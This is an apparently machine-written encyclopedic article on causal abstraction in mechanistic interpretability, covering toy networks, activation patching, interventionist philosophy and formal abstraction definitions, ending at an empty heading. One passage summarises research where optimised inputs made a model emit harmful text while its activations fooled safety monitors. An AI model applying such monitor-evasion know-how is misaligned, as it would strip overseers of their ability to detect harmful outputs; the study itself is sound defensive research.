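# Causal abstraction and interventionist theories of interpretability

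## Neural networks as causal systems

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes what a neural network computes. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the internal computations of trained networks in terms people can understand. To test whether a network implements a given algorithm, researchers change one step of the algorithm, make the matching change inside the network, and check whether their outputs still match.

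Such a theory is needed because nobody writes the algorithm that a trained network runs. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training sets the weights, of which a large language model has billions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

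### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network turns a list of numbers into an output through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, usually applies a simple non-linear function to it (the common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes the result on. A neuron's activation is the number it holds on a given input.

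Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only when both are 1. Two neurons sit in the middle, and the network leaves out the non-linear function:

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, with the answer "true" if the output is above zero.

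| p, q | h1 | h2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

A layer's activations form a point in its activation space, which has one axis per neuron. In this example neither axis corresponds to an input, because p and q each affect both neurons. But the weighted sum 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 gives back p, and −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2 gives back q. A weighted sum of this kind measures how far the point lies along a direction in the space. Several directions span a subspace. For example, two directions in a layer of 768 neurons span a plane.

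Directions matter because single neurons are often poor units of analysis. Barez and colleagues describe polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. They also report that models sometimes encode a concept as a direction, or as a low-dimensional curved surface, that involves many neurons.

Most of the networks at issue today are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one list of activations for each token position. This running list is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice:

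state after the layer = state before + attention output + MLP output

The attention part consists of many heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head scores how relevant other positions are, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. Because every component only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the contributions of all the components so far. The equation omits a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which for a fixed input behaves almost like a linear operation.

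### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a digit X from 0 to 9 and a variable Y that is true when X exceeds 5. We can add a third variable, Z, that equals X when Y is true and 0 when Y is false. If X is 7, then Y is true and Z is 7.

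An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its mechanism, and lets the rest of the model run. Suppose X is 7 and someone sets Y to false. Z drops to 0 because its mechanism still responds to Y, but X stays at 7 because Y depends on X, not the other way around. Someone who observes that Y is false can infer that X is 5 or less, but that inference is invalid when Y has been set to false by an intervention. Interventions can also produce results that never occur in the undisturbed model. If X is 3 and Y is set to true, Z is 3, although without intervention Z is always either 0 or a digit above 5.

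Interventions on different variables can be made in any order with the same result, and when several interventions target the same variable, only the last one takes effect. Later definitions rely on both properties, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use them to decide what may count as a separable component of a system. Individual activations, attention heads and perpendicular directions in activation space all qualify, so an experimenter may treat a direction as a variable in its own right.

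### The network as a causal model

A neural network fits the definition without adjustment. Its variables are the inputs, the activations and the outputs, and the mechanism of each activation is the weighted sum that produces it. The small network above is a causal model with five variables. On the input (0, 1), h1 is −0.34 and the output is −1.20, so the answer is "false". Geiger, Wu and colleagues intervene by setting h1 to 1.34 and leaving h2 at 0.94. The output becomes 0.48, and the answer changes to "true".

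*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) uses parallel notation for interventions on an algorithm and on a network. In both, some nodes take fixed values and the rest compute as usual, so an experimenter can intervene on both in the same way and compare the results. Networks are unusually easy to experiment on. Meteorologists cannot set the air pressure over an ocean, and neuroscientists can record only a fraction of a brain. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues stress that an experimenter can measure and change every variable in a network with perfect precision, and can rerun the same input as often as needed with everything else held constant.

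That freedom has a drawback, which the value 1.34 illustrates. In the table, h1 never exceeds 0.94, so no input could have put the network in the state that the intervention created. Experimenters can easily end up studying states that the network never enters, and its behavior in those states can be poor evidence about how it ordinarily works.

Every mechanism in a neural network is known, and anyone with the weights can set every variable. In a blog post on causal abstraction, the Stanford AI Lab calls it something of a paradox that people still cannot say why a deep learning model makes its predictions, even though the model is a closed, deterministic system whose causal relations are all known. Part of the difficulty is the number of variables. BERT, an early transformer that is tiny by present standards, has 12 layers with 768 activations per token position in each, so a 20-token sentence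 produces 12 × 768 × 20 = 184,320 numbers in the residual stream alone.

The larger problem is that a complete list of activations lacks the terms needed to answer the questions people ask about a model, such as whether it copes with a certain kind of input or treats different groups fairly. An explanation needs fewer variables, with meanings a person can grasp, and it must still be true of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories that sound right but have no connection to the network's internal workings. The theory therefore pairs a low-level model with a high-level model. The low-level model is the network seen as a causal model whose variables are its activations. The high-level model is the candidate algorithm written as a causal model with few, intelligible variables. Whether the high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level model depends on how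 the two respond to matching interventions.

### Reading activations and changing them

An older way to study the inside of a network is to read its activations without changing them. In probing, researchers train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations, such as the length of a sentence or the grammatical category of a word. Barez and colleagues credit this line of work, which flourished between 2016 and 2019, with a rich catalogue of information present in network activations. A probe that predicts well shows that the information can be decoded, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

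In the small network above, one direction in activation space carries complete information about the input but has no effect on the output. The output depends only on the sum h1 + h2. The difference h1 − h2 is 0, 0.60, −1.28 and −0.68 on the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). These four values are distinct, so a probe that uses only the difference can identify the input without error. But adding any amount to h1 and subtracting the same amount from h2 changes the difference while leaving the sum, and therefore the output, unchanged.

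There are reasons to expect the same in larger networks. What a component adds to the residual stream stays there until another component cancels it, whether or not later components use it. Networks can also retain details of the input that the answer does not depend on. Sutter and colleagues fed 1,280,000 random inputs to a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs that gave the same activations. In principle, then, each set of activations still determines the whole input. The unneeded detail may be hard to read off, though, because the smallest distance they measured between two points fell from about 0.085 among the inputs to about 0.0003 in the third layer. How much a probe finds therefore depends a good deal on how powerful the probe is.

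Barez and colleagues illustrate the practical consequence with a probe that flags deceptive reasoning in a model. Only targeted interventions can show whether the flag is a false alarm.

The standard intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the network with its value from another run. A second family of interventions, ablation, removes an activation's contribution. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on another input drawn at random.

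The choice of ablation method can decide the result. Take the small network on the input (1, 1), where the output is 0.08 and the answer is "true", and ablate h1. Zero ablation gives −0.52 and the answer "false". The mean of h1 over the four inputs is 0.30, so mean ablation gives −0.22, also "false". Resampling gives "false" if the random draw is (0, 0) or (0, 1), but if it is (1, 0) the output rises to 0.42 and the answer stays "true". Each method can also put the network in a state it never normally reaches. A neuron whose activation is usually near 5 may never be zero, and no input to this network gives h1 the value 0.30. Resampling uses a value the network does produce, but it can still create a combination that never occurs, as when h1 = 0.94 from one run is combined with h2 = 1.28 from another.

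### Two recurring tasks

Two tasks recur in this literature. Developmental and cognitive psychologists have long used the first, hierarchical equality, to test relational reasoning. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is the truth value of (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), which is true if both pairs match or if neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network with ReLU neurons on this task, representing each object by a random vector, and the network answered perfectly even on objects absent from training. Sutter and colleagues looked for inputs with identical activations in the same type of network.

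How does such a network do it? Geiger, Wu and colleagues compare three candidate algorithms.

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | L = (x1 = x2) and R = (x3 = x4) | L = R |
| Left equality only | L = (x1 = x2) | L = (x3 = x4) |
| Copy of the first argument | F = x1 | (F = x2) = (x3 = x4) |

All three algorithms solve the task perfectly, so tests of inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. The left-only algorithm is the first one with R removed as a separate variable and its comparison moved into the last step. The copying algorithm postpones every comparison to the last step, and it responds differently to interventions. If we run each algorithm on (A, B, C, C), where the answer is false, and replace its first intermediate variable with the value from a run on (D, D, E, E), L becomes true in the two equality algorithms. The right-hand pair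 is also equal, so the answer changes to true. In the copying algorithm, F becomes D, which still differs from B, so the answer remains false.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses the same task to ask what an internal variable represents. If the four objects are faces, the variable R correlates perfectly with whether the last two show the same expression, as long as no one intervenes on the system. The paper proposes that, at least in some cases, the variable's causal role in a suitable high-level model captures its content well. This requires more than a correlation, which the unused difference in the small network also had.

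The second task, indirect object identification, is a language task. Given "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", a competent language model should continue with "Juana", the name that is not repeated. If the second sentence begins with "Juana" instead, the answer becomes "Kristi". Researchers can therefore easily produce pairs of inputs that differ in one word and have opposite answers, which suits activation patching. Sutter and colleagues study the task in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Other researchers have traced a circuit for it, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections that they claim produces the behaviour.

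Here too, several algorithms give the same answers. A model could carry forward the repeated name itself ("Kristi") or only its position ("the second name mentioned"), and either is enough to pick out "Juana".

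## What it means to explain a network by interventions

The claim that a language model finds "Juana" by tracking the position of the repeated name is causal. It implies that changing the stored position would change the answer. Philosophers have long debated what makes such claims true and what makes one causal explanation better than another. Much research on neural networks uses interventionism, an account that the philosopher James Woodward set out in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003).

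### Causes and invariance

Millière and Buckner (2024) give the core definition in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. Woodward also defines a total cause, for which the variables between X and Y can change in response to the intervention.

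The intervention must be "surgical", meaning that it can affect Y only through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a drug that has no effect of its own, but patients who take it recover faster because of a placebo effect. Giving patients the drug speeds their recovery, even though the drug itself does not cause the improvement. Activation patching can fail in the same way. If an experimenter patches some neurons to change one variable, and those neurons also encode other information that the network uses, the answer may change because of that other information.

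On this view an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use the height of a particular plant:

height = a1 × water + a2 × fertiliser + unknown errors

The relation between water and a plant's height is not a law of nature, and it breaks down if a gardener pours the whole season's water on the plant on the last day. It still explains the plant's height, because it implies how much taller the plant would have been with more water. Woodward (1997) calls a relation invariant if it stays the same while various other things change, and Hitchcock and Woodward measure the depth of an explanation by the range of changes under which its relation stays invariant. Galileo's law of free fall gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height, but it fails for very great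 heights and on Mars. Newton's laws treat the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they cover those cases too and explain more deeply.

A relationship that holds over a wide range of values explains little if that range has gaps. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a deviant version of Galileo's law by adding a term that is zero at chosen heights and nonzero everywhere between them. The deviant law gives the correct time at each chosen height, but they deny that it explains anything. They suggest that an explanatory relationship should hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values.

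The small network with inputs p and q shows how this applies to activations. In terms of the two directions that carry p and q, its output is

output = 1.28p + 0.60q − 1.8

and the candidate algorithm answers "true" when p and q are both 1. Suppose an experimenter moves the activations along the p direction. When q is 1, the answer is "true" for any p above 0.94. When q is 0, the answer should always be "false", but it becomes "true" once p exceeds 1.41. The algorithm therefore describes the network correctly if values up to 0.94 count as 0 and values from there to 1.41 count as 1, and it fails beyond that. The neighbourhood exists, but it is lopsided, since a drop from 1 to 0.93 is enough to flip the answer.

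### The algorithmic level and the right grain

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis for a machine that processes information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply them to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The computational level describes the machine's goal, which in hierarchical equality is to report whether two pairs stand in the same relation. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that reach the goal. The implementation level describes how these are physically realised, which for a network means matrix multiplications on a chip. The three candidate algorithms for hierarchical equality differ only at the algorithmic level, and most claims in interpretability belong at that level.

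Even at the algorithmic level, a cause can be described more or less finely. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo discussed a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck at red targets of any shade and at no other colour. When she pecks at a scarlet target, Yablo held, the target's being red caused the peck, and its being scarlet did not. He called being red more proportional to the effect, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red. "The target had some colour or other" is too broad, because it includes colours she would not have pecked at.

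Critics object that a disproportionate causal claim can still be true. If a function gives Y = 6 both when X = 3 and when X = 22, Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued, it would be odd to call "X = 3 caused Y = 6" false merely because 22 would have had the same effect. Woodward agrees in a blog post, *Proportionality* (2021), and distinguishes two faults. The claim that Sophie pecked because the target was some colour or other is false, because it implies that she would peck at blue. The claim that she pecked because it was scarlet is true but omits a dependence that the explanation should include. A claim can omit more or less, so proportionality affects how good a causal claim is without determining whether it is true.

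If a subspace of the hierarchical equality network carries the left equality, L, then replacing its contents with those from a run on a matching first pair, while leaving the rest of the layer unchanged, must turn the output on (A, B, C, C) from "false" to "true". The corresponding replacement in the algorithm had the same effect. Invariance requires this control to extend to other inputs. On (A, B, C, D), the same replacement must turn "true" into "false", and the pattern should hold for objects absent from the training data.

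Proportionality helps determine what L stands for. If L's contents from a (D, D) run and an (E, E) run have the same effect, then "the first two objects match" is specific enough, and "the first two objects are both D" is too specific, like "scarlet". If the effects differ, "match" is too broad, and the algorithm needs a variable with more values.

The word "carries" also implies that the subspace represents something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations must contain information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe can test the first condition, but testing the second requires an intervention.

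The third is harder than it looks. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the both-equalities algorithm except that one pair of unlike objects puts it in the state it normally reaches for like objects, and it answers wrongly. A second algorithm with the mistake built in fits this network perfectly, and under that algorithm there is no mistake. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair, but speaking of errors inside a network sometimes requires preferring a simpler algorithm that fits less well. Hitchcock and Woodward accept a similar trade-off in science generally, where a deep theory may predict a particular case less exactly than a shallow formula.

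### Does a rock run every program?

All of this assumes that a system either follows an algorithm or does not. Hilary Putnam, in a 1988 book, and John Searle, a few years later, argued that on a permissive view of implementation nearly everything follows every algorithm. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs Putnam's version, which concerns machines that step through a finite set of states without taking any input. Its premises are these:

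1. A physical system implements a program if some mapping from its physical states to the program's states makes the two sequences of states match.
2. An ordinary physical system never returns to exactly the same total state, because signals from natural clocks, such as radiation, constantly affect it.
3. Any collection of physical states may count as a single state for the purposes of the mapping.

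With a suitable choice of labels, a rock can be said to run a program that alternates between states A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, we label the rock's condition "A" during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes and "B" during the other three. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the program requires, and the same labeling method works for any program of this kind. Searle claimed that under the right interpretation his wall was running WordStar, an early word processor. If having a mind consists in running the right program, then on this reasoning rocks have minds. The problem for interpretability is more modest but still serious, because if any such mapping counted, "the network follows algorithm X" would be true for every X.

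Chalmers disputes the first premise rather than the third, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would justify rejecting such groupings as unnatural. In his view, an implementation must also get right what the system would have done in other circumstances, including state changes that did not happen on this occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives a simple example. A rock warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3, and someone labels these states 0, 1, 0, 1 to make the rock a NOT gate that takes its own output as input. But a rock at temperature T in the evening would cool, so its temperature does not cause the next one and the rock is not a NOT gate.

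This reply is too weak on its own, as Chalmers shows by repairing Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock has a clock (a part that reliably passes through a sequence of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). Every required counterfactual is then true, and the rock implements every program that takes no input. Programs with inputs require more, but a dial and a record of all past inputs are enough. A machine that has both and always outputs zero counts as implementing a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

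Chalmers concludes that the problem comes from treating each state of a program as an unstructured whole. He proposes the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of components, each of which changes by its own rule. To implement one, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and the right transitions must follow for every combination of component values. A contrived system could still meet these conditions in principle, but each component would have to keep a record of all the others. With three components, the system would triple in size at each step and grow by a factor of about 5 × 10^47 after 100 steps.

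Neural networks pose a problem for the requirement of separate regions. Even in the small network, neither neuron belongs to p alone. Chalmers himself suspected that the requirement was too strict, and Geiger, Harding and Icard replace it. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if its states can be re-expressed in new variables without losing information, and those variables can then be grouped so that the system and the algorithm respond to interventions in the same way. They call this re-expression a translation, and an alignment map, which re-expresses the activations of one layer, is an example. It must still be possible to change one new variable without changing the others, which preserves much of what Chalmers wanted from separate regions.

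One of their own examples, a circuit with four binary inputs, shows how far this relaxes the standard. An internal variable D1 records whether the first two inputs match, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four, and the output copies D2, so D1 has no effect on the output. A new variable, defined as true when D1 and D2 agree, is true exactly when the last two inputs match. Described in terms of D1 and this new variable, the circuit implements the both-equalities algorithm. But to set the first equality to false in this description, an experimenter must fix D1 at 0 and also rewire D2 to compute whether the last two inputs differ.

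Geiger, Harding and Icard say that the circuit implements the both-equalities algorithm, because the translation gives perfect control and a correct answer to every what-if question posed in terms of the algorithm. Many people would still deny that the circuit really uses the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard themselves say that not every implementation explains much, and they have a strong reason to distinguish implementation from explanation. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, with no restriction on translations, almost any network implements any algorithm that gives the same answers.

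On their view, an explanation adds predictions about cases not yet studied. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and we credit her with the both-equalities algorithm. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should succeed on pairs of arrows. If she fails, her internal variable was tracking at best sameness within some limited domain. A convoluted translation supports no such prediction, because nothing in how the system works ensures that arrows will reach the right variable. Woodward's demand for invariance therefore also applies to new inputs and to further training.

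Chalmers wanted implementation to be an objective matter, and Geiger, Harding and Icard keep it objective only by making its conditions easy to meet. The restriction that gives a claim of implementation its content then comes from what the investigator wants to predict. That seems reasonable in interpretability, where researchers usually have something to predict, but it would hardly be acceptable in a theory of which systems have minds.

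### Mechanistic interpretability as a kind of explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition of the whole field. An explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level: it concerns the neural network itself, and not the surrounding software that samples words or calls tools.
- It is ontic: it refers to real entities inside the model, and not to convenient fictions that help people predict it.
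- It is causal-mechanistic: it traces a continuous chain of causes from input to output, without gaps. Correlations, general laws and appeals to purpose do not qualify.
- It is falsifiable, which their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), glosses as yielding testable predictions.

An explanation can be faithful to a model in two ways. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation's intermediate steps to closely match the model's activations, layer by layer, over some distribution of inputs. The copying algorithm for hierarchical equality would be behaviourally faithful to any network that solves the task, but it would not be explanatorily faithful to a network that computes the left equality.

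Causal abstraction fits this definition imperfectly. Geiger, Harding and Icard build a network by hand with four inputs, two rows of four hidden neurons and one output, and show that the both-equalities algorithm is an exact abstraction of it. No variable in the algorithm corresponds to the second row of neurons. An abstraction may omit such details by design, but someone who reads "without gaps" strictly would call this a gap in the explanation. The ontic condition raises a related difficulty, since it is unclear whether a variable that appears only after a translation counts as a real entity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem open to counting it as one, because they compare a network's features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them.

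Some objections concern the aim itself. People mostly deal with AI systems in which a model works with tools, search procedures or other models, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that model-level explanations may not account for how the whole system behaves. They also concede that a correct low-level account may not yield a higher-level one, and note that physicists do not generally know whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. The project also depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. Nobody has established this, and some networks may rely partly on memorised answers or loose collections of heuristics.

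Another objection is that networks can easily do the same thing in different ways. McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed layers from the language model Chinchilla 7B while it recalled facts, and found that later layers typically compensated enough to restore about 70% of the original output. In Woodward's terms, a removed layer could be a direct cause of the answer but have only a small total effect. Bailey and colleagues (2024) optimised inputs that made a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless. Monitors that read the activations caught almost none of these cases, and the attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. When the defenders retrained a monitor after each attack, new attacks defeated it more than 70 times in a row.

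Such results do not establish the critics' conclusion that searching for the components responsible for a behaviour has limited value for safety. A good abstraction already allows many activation patterns to count as one value of a high-level variable, much as many shades count as red, and McGrath and colleagues discovered the compensation by intervening. The results do count against narrow claims. A direction that represents "harmful request" on ordinary inputs may not do so on inputs that an adversary has chosen, and an explanation that names one layer but omits its backup leads to wrong predictions about what would happen if that layer were removed.

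## When one causal model is an abstraction of another

According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, a network implements an algorithm if the two respond to interventions in the same way. To make this exact, we have to match each state of the network to a state of the algorithm, and each intervention on the network to an intervention on the algorithm. The definitions come from general work on causal modelling, where scientists often describe one system at several levels of detail.

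Doctors once treated total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds called LDL and HDL, as a cause of heart disease. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that trials which changed total cholesterol through diet contradicted one another, because some diets raised LDL, which harms the heart, and others raised HDL, which protects it. Raising total cholesterol has no definite effect, so a model with total cholesterol as its only cause cannot be consistent with one that keeps LDL and HDL separate.

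### Exact transformation

Rubenstein and colleagues compare two causal models that include random background factors. Each model comes with a list of allowed interventions, since some interventions are impossible or of no interest. Two maps connect the models. The map τ (tau) turns each state of the low-level model, meaning a value for every variable, into a state of the high-level model. The map ω (omega) turns each allowed low-level intervention into an allowed high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if

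τ(P_L[i]) = P_H[ω(i)] for every allowed low-level intervention i

Here P_L[i] is the probability distribution over low-level states after intervention i, and τ(P_L[i]) is the distribution we get by translating each of those states into a high-level state. ω(i) is the corresponding high-level intervention, and P_H[ω(i)] is the distribution over high-level states after it. In words, intervening on the low-level model and then translating the resulting states gives the same distribution as translating the intervention and applying it to the high-level model. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the two models' distributions must also match, after translation, when neither model is disturbed.

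The map ω must send at least one low-level intervention to every allowed high-level intervention, so that the high-level model includes no intervention that nobody could carry out. It must also preserve order. For example, removing one of the two light bulbs in a room is part of removing both, and the high-level counterparts of these interventions must stand in the same relation. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that an experimenter can then add interventions one after another and the two models will agree at every step. They also prove that an exact transformation of an exact transformation is itself exact.

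Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate the definition with a voting example. A campaign can run one, both or neither of two advertisements, and 99 people then vote for or against a proposition. The voters form three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The high-level model replaces the 99 votes with three group totals, and the overall count with a variable for which side won. The map τ adds up the votes within each group, and ω leaves interventions on the advertisements unchanged. Each group has 2^33 (about 8.6 billion) possible voting patterns but only 34 possible totals. Although τ discards nearly all this detail, the high-level model still predicts the effect of each advertisement exactly.

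Only the advertisements can be changed in this example, and that restriction matters. If an experimenter could also fix voter 3's vote, it would be unclear which high-level intervention should correspond to that change.

### Why exact transformation is too permissive

Beckers and Halpern object that an exact transformation can connect models that differ in ways we care about. One reason is that a causal link may not show up in the probabilities. Let X be 0 or 1, and let a fair coin decide whether Y equals X or its opposite. In every individual case, changing X changes Y. But Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X is, so a high-level model in which Y is a coin toss unconnected to X satisfies the equation. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) has a similar case where the high-level model loses a causal link and still counts as an exact transformation.

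The remedy is to compare deterministic models case by case, for each setting of the background factors. Neural networks fit this approach well because the input fixes everything else. If L[i] is the state of the low-level model after intervention i, and H[j] is the state of the high-level model after intervention j, the equation becomes

τ(L[i]) = H[ω(i)]

The other reason is that exact transformation lets us choose ω separately from τ. Suppose a switch controls a lamp, and the allowed interventions are doing nothing, setting the switch to on, and setting it to off. The high-level model has the same two variables, but the lamp controls the switch. If τ leaves every state unchanged and ω translates "set the switch to on" as "set the lamp to on", and likewise for off, then the two models agree on the states of the switch and lamp after every allowed intervention. The equation therefore holds,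 even though the high-level model reverses cause and effect.

In a τ-abstraction, τ determines ω. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) spells out the rule, which works like this:

1. Take every low-level state that is compatible with the intervention, including states that would never occur.
2. Translate each of them with τ.
3. If some high-level intervention is compatible with exactly the resulting states, it is the counterpart. If there is none, the low-level intervention has no counterpart.

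In the lamp example, the states compatible with "switch on" are (switch on, lamp on) and (switch on, lamp off). Only the high-level intervention "switch on" is compatible with the same two states, so ω must translate a low-level change to the switch into a high-level change to the switch. The reversed model then fails, because in that model the switch has no effect on the lamp. In the vote, fixing voter 3's vote at "for" is compatible with any total from 1 to 33 in that voter's group. No high-level intervention is compatible with exactly those totals, so fixing that one vote has no high-level counterpart. Fixing all 33 votes in the group so that 20 are in favour corresponds to setting the group's total to 20.

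### Strong and constructive abstraction

A τ-abstraction can still be uninformative if few interventions are allowed. Suppose again that experimenters can change only the advertisements. In one possible high-level model, the result depends directly on the advertisements and the background factors, and the group totals have no effect. This model predicts the winner correctly after every allowed intervention, but it absurdly implies that votes do not matter. Tests that change only a network's inputs have the same weakness, and all three algorithms for hierarchical equality pass them.

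A strong abstraction must allow every high-level intervention, so each one must have a low-level counterpart with the same effect. That rules out the absurd model, in which setting all three group totals to 33 would have no effect on the winner, even though the proposition passes when all 99 people vote in favour.

Beckers and Halpern expect a special case of strong abstraction, called constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables, and its value depends only on that cluster. The clusters don't overlap, and low-level variables that correspond to no high-level variable go into a leftover cluster. The vote is an example, since each group total has its own 33 voters. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive.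 *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so if the conjecture is true, its technical conditions must exclude them.

Geiger and colleagues apply this definition to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction*. They define an alignment as the clusters plus a map for each cluster from its activations to a value of the high-level variable. These maps determine τ, and also ω for interventions that set whole clusters. In their hand-built network for hierarchical equality, four neurons in the first hidden row form the cluster for the left equality, the other four form the cluster for the right equality, and the second hidden row belongs to the leftover cluster.

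Geiger and colleagues also relax Beckers and Halpern's requirement that each cluster's map assign a high-level value to every possible setting of the cluster. They let the map be undefined for some settings. A network's activations can take a vast range of values that no input produces, and an alignment may not cover them.

### Simplifying a network in three operations

Any alignment breaks down into three operations. Marginalization removes variables, variable merge combines several variables into one, and value merge treats several values of a variable as the same value. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate them on a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

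y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

z = ½(y1 + y2 + y3)

On the input (7, 2), y1 is 5, y2 is 0, y3 is 9, and the output z is 7. At most one of y1 and y2 is above zero, and their sum is the absolute difference between the two inputs.

The first operation removes y3. Both inputs are positive, so y3 always equals x1 + x2, and the output can be written as z = ½(y1 + y2 + x1 + x2). The second operation combines y1 and y2 into a single variable Y*, whose value is a pair of numbers. For the input (7, 2), Y* is (5, 0). The calculation is the same, but an experimenter can no longer set y1 without also setting y2.

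The last operation reduces the pair to one of two values, 1 if x1 is at least x2 and 0 otherwise. (The paper states the test as y1 ≥ 0, which every ReLU output passes. The test that works is y2 = 0.) The output rule becomes

z = Y* × x1 + (1 − Y*) × x2

This reads "if x1 is at least x2, output x1, else output x2", and it gives the right answer on every input.

Geiger and colleagues present the simplified model as a constructive abstraction of the original network, but it fails the definition because the two can give different outputs when someone intervenes on Y*. When the network runs on (1, 2) with y1 and y2 set to the values they have on (7, 2), which are 5 and 0, its output is ½(5 + 0 + 3) = 4. The corresponding intervention on the simplified model sets Y* to 1, and the output is x1, which is 1.

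| Model | Output rule | Output on (7, 2) | Output on (1, 2) with y1 and y2 from (7, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | ½(y1 + y2 + y3) | 7 | 4 |
| y3 removed | ½(y1 + y2 + x1 + x2) | 7 | 4 |
| y1 and y2 combined | same, with Y* = (y1, y2) | 7 | 4 |
| Y* reduced to 0 or 1 | x1 if Y* = 1, else x2 | 7 | 1 |
| Y* reduced to the gap, y1 + y2 | ½(gap + x1 + x2) | 7 | 4 |

The problem is that the pairs (5, 0) and (1, 0) both become 1, although they affect the output differently. Values can be merged safely only if they have the same effect on the rest of the model. The merge in the last row of the table meets this condition because the output depends on y1 and y2 only through their sum. That version is an exact abstraction, and it describes a different algorithm, which takes the average of the two numbers and adds half the gap between them. The network never selects between x1 and x2, even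 though a program that does so gives the same answers.

An earlier version of the paper by Geiger and colleagues contains a simpler case where merging values breaks an abstraction. A low-level variable X is 0 or 1, and Y = X + 2. Suppose we merge both values of X into one, True, and leave Y unchanged. The high-level model then needs a rule that gives Y when X is True, but Y can be 2 or 3. Their procedure for building a high-level model from an alignment yields the empty rule "Y equals Y", so both (True, 2) and (True, 3) are solutions. The low-level model, in which X is 0 by default, has only one solution, which translates to (True, 2). In the example of Sophie's pecking, by contrast, merging scarlet and crimson into "red" loses nothing.

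Merging variables can create causal loops. If A affects B and B affects C, then combining A and C gives a variable that both affects B and is affected by it. Geiger and colleagues allow for such loops by treating a causal model as a set of equations, which may have one solution, several or none. They show, for instance, that a sorting procedure has an abstraction with loops in which every sorted list is a solution.

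### When concepts share neurons

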